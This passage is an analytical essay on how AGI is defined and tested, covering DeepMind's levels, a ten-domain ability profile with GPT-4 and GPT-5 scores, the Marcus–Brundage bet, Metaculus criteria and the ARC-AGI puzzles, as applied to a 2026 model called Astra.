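From Level 2 (Competent) upward, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. They would compare its English writing with that of fluent, literate adults, not people who never learned the language. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging AGI.

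A 2025 revision of the paper renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the chatbots at the same level. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites this revision for the claim that AI has reached Emerging AGI and no further. That is weak support, because the revision still dates its rating to September 2023 and rates no newer models, so we can't use it to place Astra.

Morris and colleagues deliberately left open which tasks count, how many of them a system must do, and whether any are compulsory, so anyone who wanted to rate Astra would have to settle these questions. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people have gaps too. They say a critic can refute a rating by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't, but they think the remaining failures would eventually be too specialised to matter.

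Until someone answers those questions, the grid is mainly useful as a vocabulary. Two people who seem to contradict each other may be talking about different levels on it. In the grid's terms, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI arrived in 2023 refers to Emerging AGI. Most older definitions correspond roughly to Competent AGI, and Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter to the Exceptional level.

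*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection that DeepMind's grid grades performance finely but treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality as well. This matters for jagged systems, because a system that is Competent at 10% of cognitive tasks and one that is Competent at 45% can both be rated Emerging AGI, though the second is far more useful.

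### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of abilities that DeepMind had not. Under its definition, AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Thirty-three people put their names to it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Kevin McGrew and Gary Marcus. Forrester presumably had this definition in mind when it accused Marcus of moving the goalposts.

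Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of how human mental abilities fit together. Psychologists gave many people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. For example, if people who remember lists of digits well also remember lists of words well, one memory ability may explain both results. More than a century of this work, known as factor analysis, has produced a hierarchy with three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and defined a score of 100% as AGI.

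For full marks in science, a model needs the top grade in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take in secondary school. In most branches of mathematics, school-level problems account for half the marks and competition or university problems for the rest.

The reasoning tests come more directly from psychology. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and finds the missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues used two private sets of these puzzles and presented each puzzle both as pictures and in words, so a model with poor vision could still show that it had found the rule. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the rule for sorting the cards changes without warning, and a model passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors. The working memory tests include putting nonsense words in alphabetical order and answering questions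 about a full-length film, including some the film doesn't answer. To test long-term storage, the tester asks for a detail mentioned earlier in the day, such as an address.

On several tasks the testers switch off search and other tools to see whether the model itself has the ability. Existing benchmarks serve as evidence, each with a pass mark, but a pass usually counts only if the model can also handle reworded questions. Anyone can grade by hand, and different graders may reach different totals.

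| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New puzzles, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2% | 4% |
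| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage. Both lost marks for retrieval because they often made up facts. For speed, both earned marks for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer.

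These are results for models from 2023 and 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same two totals on the project's website. Neither can be used as a score for Astra or any other model released in 2026. Todd expected GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, to do better than 57% with a good harness, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach human level in every domain.

### How much depends on the weights

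GPT-5's total is a plain sum: 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. To see what the weights contribute, we can write the total as

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀,

where each s is the fraction of the available marks that the model earned in a domain, and the weights w add up to 100%. For GPT-5, s is 0.9 in general knowledge, 1.0 in mathematics, 0 in long-term storage and so on.

Suppose we care most about academic skills, so we give general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20% each and divide the remaining 40% equally among the other seven domains. GPT-5 earns 58 of the 60 points for the academic domains and 16 of the 40 for the rest, for a total of 74%. If we instead care most about memory and give the three memory domains 20% each, GPT-5 earns 16 of the 60 points for memory and 28 of the 40 for the rest, so the same results give a total of 44%.

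Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they didn't want to assume which abilities matter most in a machine. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, predicts how well people do on other tests, but it may not for AI. That caution is sensible, but equal weights still depend on how we divide abilities into domains. Memory gets 30% because it appears as three domains. If we merged them into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5 would score about 65%.

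GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The scores are therefore good evidence of progress, but the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI depends mostly on how the scores were combined.

### Averages and floors

A more serious problem with the total is that a weighted average can't reflect the idea that one deep gap is disqualifying. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and they say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine whose performance is limited by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

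If we took the engine comparison literally, we would score a system by its worst domain, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get zero. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar rule. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores a system in each family by its worst result there. To reach a given level, the system must pass a threshold in every family. The level labelled AGI also requires sustained self-improvement. GPT-5 would fail any such rule that gave long-term storage its own threshold, even a very low one. But when the worst result sets the score, one badly designed test can hold a system back, and adding tests to a family can lower its score but never raise it.

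*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) shows that averages also hide differences within a domain. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. The paper suggests plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty. A dependable model succeeds at nearly everything up to some difficulty and then declines, whereas a jagged one has successes and failures across the whole range. The plot would reveal the models that solve advanced mathematics but fail at elementary-school problems.

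*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's newer framework, lists ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework leaves speed to be measured separately because it depends partly on hardware. The list has no separate faculties for general knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics, which together account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

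Testers first give an AI system many unpublished tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they admit that researchers still need to demonstrate this link.

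They have not rated any actual system in this way, and their example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Huxiu's account of current models' strengths and weaknesses, which it attached to this framework, therefore can't have come from testing under it. They think good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many existing ones are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

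Requiring strength in every faculty can easily become too strict. Burnell and colleagues describe a system below the human median in any one faculty as having significant weaknesses, but nearly everyone is below the median in something. If the ten faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which raises the figure, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only about one person in eleven would manage it, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The score of 100% in *A Definition of AGI* is also beyond most people, because full marks on the Raven's puzzles require a result at or above the 90th percentile.

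Requiring mastery, or even median ability, in every faculty conflicts with the principle from the Nature comment by Chen and colleagues that a definition almost every human fails is a bad one. The full-profile view can meet this objection by requiring only that no faculty fall far below what nearly all adults have. GPT-5 would still have failed, because nearly all adults can remember a conversation from yesterday. A defender of current systems might reply that a person who loses the ability to form new memories is still intelligent. That is true, but such a person can no longer do most of what a typical adult does, and the full-profile criterion requires matching that whole range.

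### Memory in the harness

Developers work around the missing memory by letting a model read a very large amount of text at once, or by having it write notes and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They say that holding everything in working memory takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of context. Web search can also cover for a model's unreliable recall, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience.

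Some enthusiasts say that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right harness. Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in the underlying skills. Even if they aren't, he argues, building the harness is a large part of the challenge, so if nobody has built it, we don't have AGI yet. He also worries that announcing AGI early plays down how drastic the real thing would be.

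His second answer is correct about a harness that doesn't exist, but it doesn't apply to one that does. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps. That is much less than remembering weeks of work, but it shows that a harness can make up for a lot that a model lacks. So we should be careful with Todd's early 2026 list of things AI still did worse than almost anyone, which included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, finding its way around visual environments, running a vending machine when someone is trying to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Someone would need to recheck each of these with current systems.

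Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools such as a memory outside the model. Companies often don't disclose how a system works, its parts may not be separable, and a model tested without its tools would behave differently from the product people use. They concede that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and that a memory test becomes a search test if the system can look up a historical event. At a minimum, they say, the people in the comparison group should have the same tools.

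I expect most supporters of a capability-based definition to end up on the same side, because Morris and colleagues' first principle is that the mechanism doesn't matter. The sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* also support this view. A system with good notes could recall an address or summarise yesterday's draft. Other items are harder to pass this way, such as applying a user's preferences for weeks without a reminder. If a system with notes did all of this reliably, it would be hard to deny it the marks just because its memory was in a file. If it failed after a few days, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict, the gap would be real whether or not we called the notes memory.

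### Tests made for people

A person's score on an intelligence test is informative because psychologists have spent decades checking what else it predicts. Nobody has done this for AI on a comparable scale. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may not measure the intended ability in machines, or may have little to do with the tasks people care about.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on factor analysis, which finds the ways in which people differ. An ability that every test-taker has to about the same degree can't show up as a factor, however important it is. A machine might lack such an ability and still do well on every test on the list. Todd similarly guesses that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

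Dhar and colleagues doubt that intelligence tests are a good guide to a model's usefulness. They compared models' results on two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that people often didn't prefer the model with the higher puzzle score. Puzzle scores were also a poor guide to performance on practical tasks such as answering programming questions. These findings are a good reason not to use an AGI score to choose a model for office work. They are a weaker objection to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. LMArena votes also don't measure ability alone.

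These doubts affect passes more than failures. When a model passes a human test, such as the bar exam, we can infer less about its other abilities than when a person passes. But if a model can't recall what a user told it yesterday, we don't need a theory of intelligence to conclude that it can't do that. A failure is misleading mainly when the test format causes it, as might happen in a test of how fast someone can draw circles with a mouse. Human tests are therefore better for finding gaps in a profile than for showing that the profile is complete.

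### Do the abilities rise and fall together?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a technical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated, and he proposed a single factor, *g*, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI, treating 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

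Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If that combination accounted for all of the variation, one number per model would be enough to reconstruct every score. He had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The combination accounted for 90% of the variation between these models, compared with 40–60% typically in human testing.

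Some of that is because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the figure dropped to 77%. He also compared models released close together. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies taking different technical paths, such as training for code or giving models tools, after a period when everyone was building larger versions of the same thing.

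The evidence for a fall is weak, because there are only seven models on each side, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, he reports a further drop to 64% for models released after September 2024, but he had only four such models, too few for a significance test. Where he could compare his results with randomly shuffled data, he confirmed one general factor every time and never a second.

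Krakauer also argues that, apart from the general factor, models gain one skill at the expense of another. After he subtracted the factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction produces most of this pattern. The general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. Any five quantities that vary equally and add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive may be more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

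Models can have jagged abilities even if their scores share a strong general factor. The factor does make it safer to infer one of the five scores from another, because a model that is good at one benchmark is usually good at the rest. But it measures whether scores move together, not how high they are. If every model scores zero on a test, there is no variation to analyse, so this method would miss the zeros that GPT-4 and GPT-5 share in long-term storage. All five benchmarks also consist of written questions with checkable answers, the kind of work in which GPT-5 was already strongest. Models can improve on all of them and still have the gaps in memory, vision and hearing that the ten-domain profile found.

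## Passing a list of named feats

Scores on a profile of abilities can rise for years without agreement on what score would count as general intelligence. Some people avoid this problem by listing specific feats a machine would have to perform, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. They publish the list before any machine can perform the feats, so anyone who later wants to change it has to do so in public.

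### Four conditions on Metaculus

The best-known short list is on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked the site's users when someone would announce an AI system that could do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the machine from a person.
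2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. One of its questions is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."
3. Do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data can include fewer than ten SAT exams.
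4. Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all four and be able to explain what it is doing, for instance by talking through an SAT problem. This rules out four specialised programs bundled together.

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, shared a tally in which only the Atari game remained unmet. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the tally credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. The tally was loose, because it used three different models for a question about one. GPT-3 scored only about 78% on WinoGrande, the version of the Winograd test that the question gives as an example. GPT-4 had also almost certainly seen more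 than ten SAT exams, because OpenAI trained it on so much of the internet. These problems matter a great deal for forecasting how the question will resolve, but hardly at all for judging whether today's models can do school mathematics.

Montezuma's Revenge was hard for older AI systems because a player has to climb, jump and dodge for some time before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from. Language models struggle more with keeping track of a long game. *TextAtari* (2025) turned classic Atari screens into written descriptions, with tasks of up to 100,000 steps, and reported that language agents struggled with tasks that long.

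By the autumn of 2026 this looked like much less of an obstacle. The hobbyist CozyBlaze got Astra to finish Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 3,300 tool calls and for under $600 in API fees. Notebookcheck reports that the game paused whenever Astra needed to think and that the raw footage lasted roughly 24 hours. CozyBlaze played down the achievement. Still, if Astra can finish Portal that way, it can probably explore 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours, provided the game may pause. That might not count as *learning* the game, since players have been posting maps of it online for decades and Astra has presumably read some of them.

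The median forecast date moved much closer and then slipped back, even though AI improved quickly over the whole period. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. By late October 2025 the median had slipped to October 2027. In a 2026 forecast that probably predates Astra, Metaculus users put it at 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability running from September 2026 to November 2029. The most likely explanation for the slip is that users are forecasting when someone will run these exact tests under these exact conditions, and no company has much reason to do that.

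Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general" AI system, rather than the first "weakly general" one. Manifold, a prediction market, has a copy titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It describes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio and try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, pass exams in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. The Metaculus median was June 2033 in October 2025 and November 2030 in the 2026 forecast. Manifold's figure was 2036, but that is an expected value, which a few very late guesses can make later.

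### Ten tasks and a bet

The second list is longer and much more demanding. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. (Both men have pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so they are really betting on who picks the charities.)

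At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

A panel of judges that both men accept will decide, with broad discretion. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may use modest resources to adapt a system to a task, with a guideline of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges are supposed to consider whether a task is feasible, so an AI system doesn't fail just because no company has tried it.

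Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two are expert work, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. The middle column below is based on the assumption that they listed the tasks in that order. The last column is a rough estimate, because the judges may not rule until after 2027.

| Task | Human level | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
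| 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters' motives | Ordinary adult | Unproven |
| 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Likely |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times quality, without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Unproven |
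| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Likely, if the game can pause |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Unproven |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert | Unproven |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Limit of human ability | Doubtful |
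| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | Limit of human ability | Doubtful |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help | Limit of human ability | Arguable |
| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Limit of human ability | Likely |

The evidence is strongest for the tenth task, which Marcus and Brundage softened after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A system now has to formalise all 20 papers chosen from different areas of mathematics, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or can be found with a limited amount of extra reading. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which is harder than most papers the judges would pick, but success in one area doesn't guarantee success on all 20.

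The evidence for video games includes Portal and Astra's score of 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this run cost $18,817, well within the bet's allowance. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small puzzles that wait for the player to move, and "almost any new video game" also includes fast games that don't wait.

GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it can probably manage the feat involving a novel. It did much worse at working memory and vision, both of which are needed to follow a feature film. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but a test of whether a system knows when to laugh is hard to design and even harder to pass.

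Language models make things up when they write obituaries and legal briefs. A good harness could look up every case a brief cites, so the problem seems solvable within the bet's cost limit. The verdict may depend on how many briefs the judges read. If a system invents a case in one brief out of 50, it has an 82% chance of writing ten briefs with no invented cases (0.98¹⁰), but only a 13% chance of doing so for a hundred.

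The same issue is clearer with bug-free code. OpenAI says Astra can keep notes through a long programming session and search its earlier work, so it doesn't lose track of why a fix failed. In the launch post, an engineer at the trading firm Jane Street says Astra's code needs "less iteration to reach production quality". That is praise, but code that needs less iteration still has bugs. Few professional programmers could reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug either.

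There is little sign of prize-winning books or films. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of scored predictions, includes an easier creative task: turning a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with at least ten hours of play that is as good as one of the genre's admired works. Two AI models that helped with the scoring agreed that this should count as clearly not met. Scientific discovery is further along. The Navier–Stokes proof addresses one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether it is a paradigm-shifting discovery.

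### The same system on both lists

Astra almost certainly has the ability to pass the Winograd and SAT tests on the Metaculus list, and given GPT-4.5's result, it could reasonably be expected to pass the Turing test. Portal suggests that it could also manage Montezuma's Revenge. So Astra probably meets the four conditions for a weakly general system as ordinarily understood, even if its training data breaks the rule about SAT exams and the Metaculus question stays open for years.

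Astra probably fails the ten-task test. Books and screenplays look out of reach, and the discovery came from a different, stronger model. Even if Astra succeeds at all seven remaining tasks, it falls one short of the threshold. The judges might treat OpenAI's models as one adapted system, since the rules exclude only ten completely separate systems. The discovery could then count, making eight possible, but only if the system also succeeds at the other seven. If each of those eight tasks had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be only 43%.

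The verdicts differ mainly because Anthony chose tasks that a typical graduate finds easy, while Marcus and Brundage included some that hardly anyone can do. In their bet, a system that matched ordinary adults on the first four tasks and was also an expert lawyer and programmer would score six and lose. It would need at least two of the four feats at the limit of human ability to reach eight. Anthony also requires a system to meet every condition, so failure at one unimportant old video game can delay a positive result, whereas the bet allows any two failures.

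### Coffee, a degree and a job

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware. Several older tests focus mainly on such tasks. In the coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an ordinary house it has never seen, finds the coffee, the machine, the water and a mug, and makes a cup. Each step is easy for an adult, but no two kitchens are alike, so a robot can't rely on a memorised routine.

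The AGI Society lists the coffee test among proposals reviewed in a survey at its 2020 conference. In the Robot Student Test, a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as other students and earns a degree. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a machine has to improvise solutions from whatever objects are in the room. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. That must have seemed demanding in 2001, when engineers wrote most programs line by line. Language models come close to passing by default, because developers can't fully explain most of what the models produce.

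Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of robotics, proposed the employment test in 2005. He argued that human-level AI must be able to do most of the jobs people are paid for, and that we could measure progress by the share of jobs machines can do acceptably. He wanted engineers to build a system that people could teach, as an employer trains a new worker, rather than a separate machine for each job.

The AGI Society's comparison table sets these and newer proposals beside Astra's results. For Turing's original test and the Lovelace Test, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models rather than a test of Astra. The Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The table also includes work on robotics, automated science and self-driving cars. Specialised systems such as driverless taxis do well in some of these areas, but people don't consider them AGI.

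The nearest thing to recent evidence on the coffee test is a pair of experiments with a four-legged robot at Anthropic, which its co-founder Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 466*. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks alone, and people working with its help needed 181 minutes to do them all. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 working alone took nine minutes and 35 seconds to do every task except repositioning a ball. This is remarkable progress for a model built for general use, but a robot that has trouble with a ball is still some way from filling a coffee machine in an unfamiliar kitchen.

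### The charge of moving the goalposts

Forrester is largely right that Marcus's list reaches toward superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks push at the limits of the most proficient humans. A reader commented under the original post that tasks seven to nine verged on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. No human alive is likely to manage eight of the ten, so the list conflicts with the principle that a definition of general intelligence shouldn't exclude nearly everyone.

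But a standard can be high without having been raised. Marcus took the tasks from essays he wrote in 2023 and 2024, and Brundage, who expected AI to do well, accepted them at very long odds. They have since amended two tasks, making the mathematics task easier and probably making the obituary task harder by requiring that obituaries match the New York Times. Marcus put his name to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, after the bet. So when Huang made his announcement, Marcus had two published standards to choose from, and readers can fairly criticise him for picking the harder one.

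His side can also say that critics have some reason to demand difficult feats, because earlier tests proved easier to pass than their designers expected. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd questions in 2011 as an improvement on the Turing test, because they seemed to require common sense. By 2019 language models trained on similar questions were getting more than 90% right, and hardly anyone thought those models had the common sense of an adult. Forecasters have also underestimated progress on fixed benchmarks. *AI Forecasting* (2023) reports that first-year progress on two exam-style tests was at the far optimistic end of what forecasters had thought possible.

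A better objection to how people use the bet is that Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success on eight tasks would be *strong evidence* of generality. They didn't say that a system must succeed on eight to be general. Plenty of fit people couldn't finish a marathon, and Astra's likely failure similarly doesn't show that it isn't AGI. Marcus needs a different argument for that.

Forrester published its own standard in August 2025, defining AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It forecast that the first of four stages, "competent" AGI, would arrive between 2026 and 2030. In Forrester's assessment, Astra builds tools well, learns only within a single session, and collaborates unreliably. Marcus's standard may be too demanding, but Forrester's is too lenient, because a first-stage system only has to be effective "within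 a specific domain under close supervision". That's a useful description of many current AI products, but it gives up most of what the word "general" is supposed to mean.

### Training for the test

How much a feat tells us depends on how likely a system without general ability would be to manage it. We can express this as a ratio:

P(pass | general) / P(pass | not general)

Suppose we are 20% confident that a system is general, and we think a general system would pass a certain test 90% of the time and a narrow one 5% of the time. A general system is then 18 times as likely to pass as a narrow one, so a pass raises our confidence to about 82%. Now suppose developers find a way to train narrow systems until 60% of them pass. A general system is then only 1.5 times as likely to pass, and a pass raises our confidence only to about 27%.

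This is why it can be reasonable to think less of a test after a machine passes it. But the critic needs independent evidence that a narrow system could pass, such as a model that answers Winograd questions correctly but shows no common sense elsewhere. If the only evidence that the test was too easy is that a machine passed it, the critic is moving the goalposts.

Both lists include rules meant to limit training for the test. Anthony capped the number of SAT exams and the hours of play, while Marcus and Brundage specified new films, new novels, new games and arbitrary proofs, and capped the cost of adapting a system. New material stops a model from memorising answers, but a company can still train on thousands of similar films or games, and a pass might then show little beyond skill at that kind of task. Small private tests help somewhat. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark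 Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes a self-built ten-room text adventure with three keys to find and a rotating room controlled by a crank in another room. James was writing about it by April 2026, and Claude Opus 5 solved it that summer. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained for one hobbyist's game, but ten rooms are a small sample.

Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that any fixed test measures only a small part of intelligence, and adds that developers tune their models to it, at least indirectly. His alternative resembles Nilsson's idea of a teachable worker. A judge secretly designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as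 well as a skilled human.

Companies can't train specifically for Ng's test because nobody knows the job in advance, so a pass would mean more than another benchmark record. But the test loses the main attraction of a list because the judge chooses the job. Judges can pick one that suits the machine well or badly, depending on what they already think of it, and the losing side can always blame the choice.

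## Learning new tasks as efficiently as people do

Ng's judge keeps the job secret so that developers can't prepare a system for it. François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on the same worry. He argues that developers can give a system almost any particular skill with enough training data, so a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence. He would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this standard, a model gets credit for quickly learning a game that nobody has written about, but not for knowing the contents of a law library.

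Chollet set out this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded with Mike Knoop, turned it into a definition of AGI. The foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". That requires both breadth and efficiency, and a system could have one without the other. For example, it might learn puzzles faster than people do but be hopeless at learning to negotiate.

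### Grid puzzles

The first test based on this idea, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes only very basic prior knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

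AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved around 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without first reasoning step by step still did badly in 2026. Reasoning models made the breakthrough, which ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

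ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best contest entry that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

Some of that progress may be what Chollet warned about. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched the puzzles' number codes to the right colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. Gemini had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training. A company can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden test puzzles are then no longer very new to the model. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether companies had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised their scores.

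### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, notice what changes and work out what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

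The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden and uses half to test commercial models and half for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and work differently, so practising on the public set should be of limited use.

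Early models had plenty of knowledge about games but were bad at learning new ones. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a model would mistake the game it was playing for a familiar one, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and couldn't correct the mistake.

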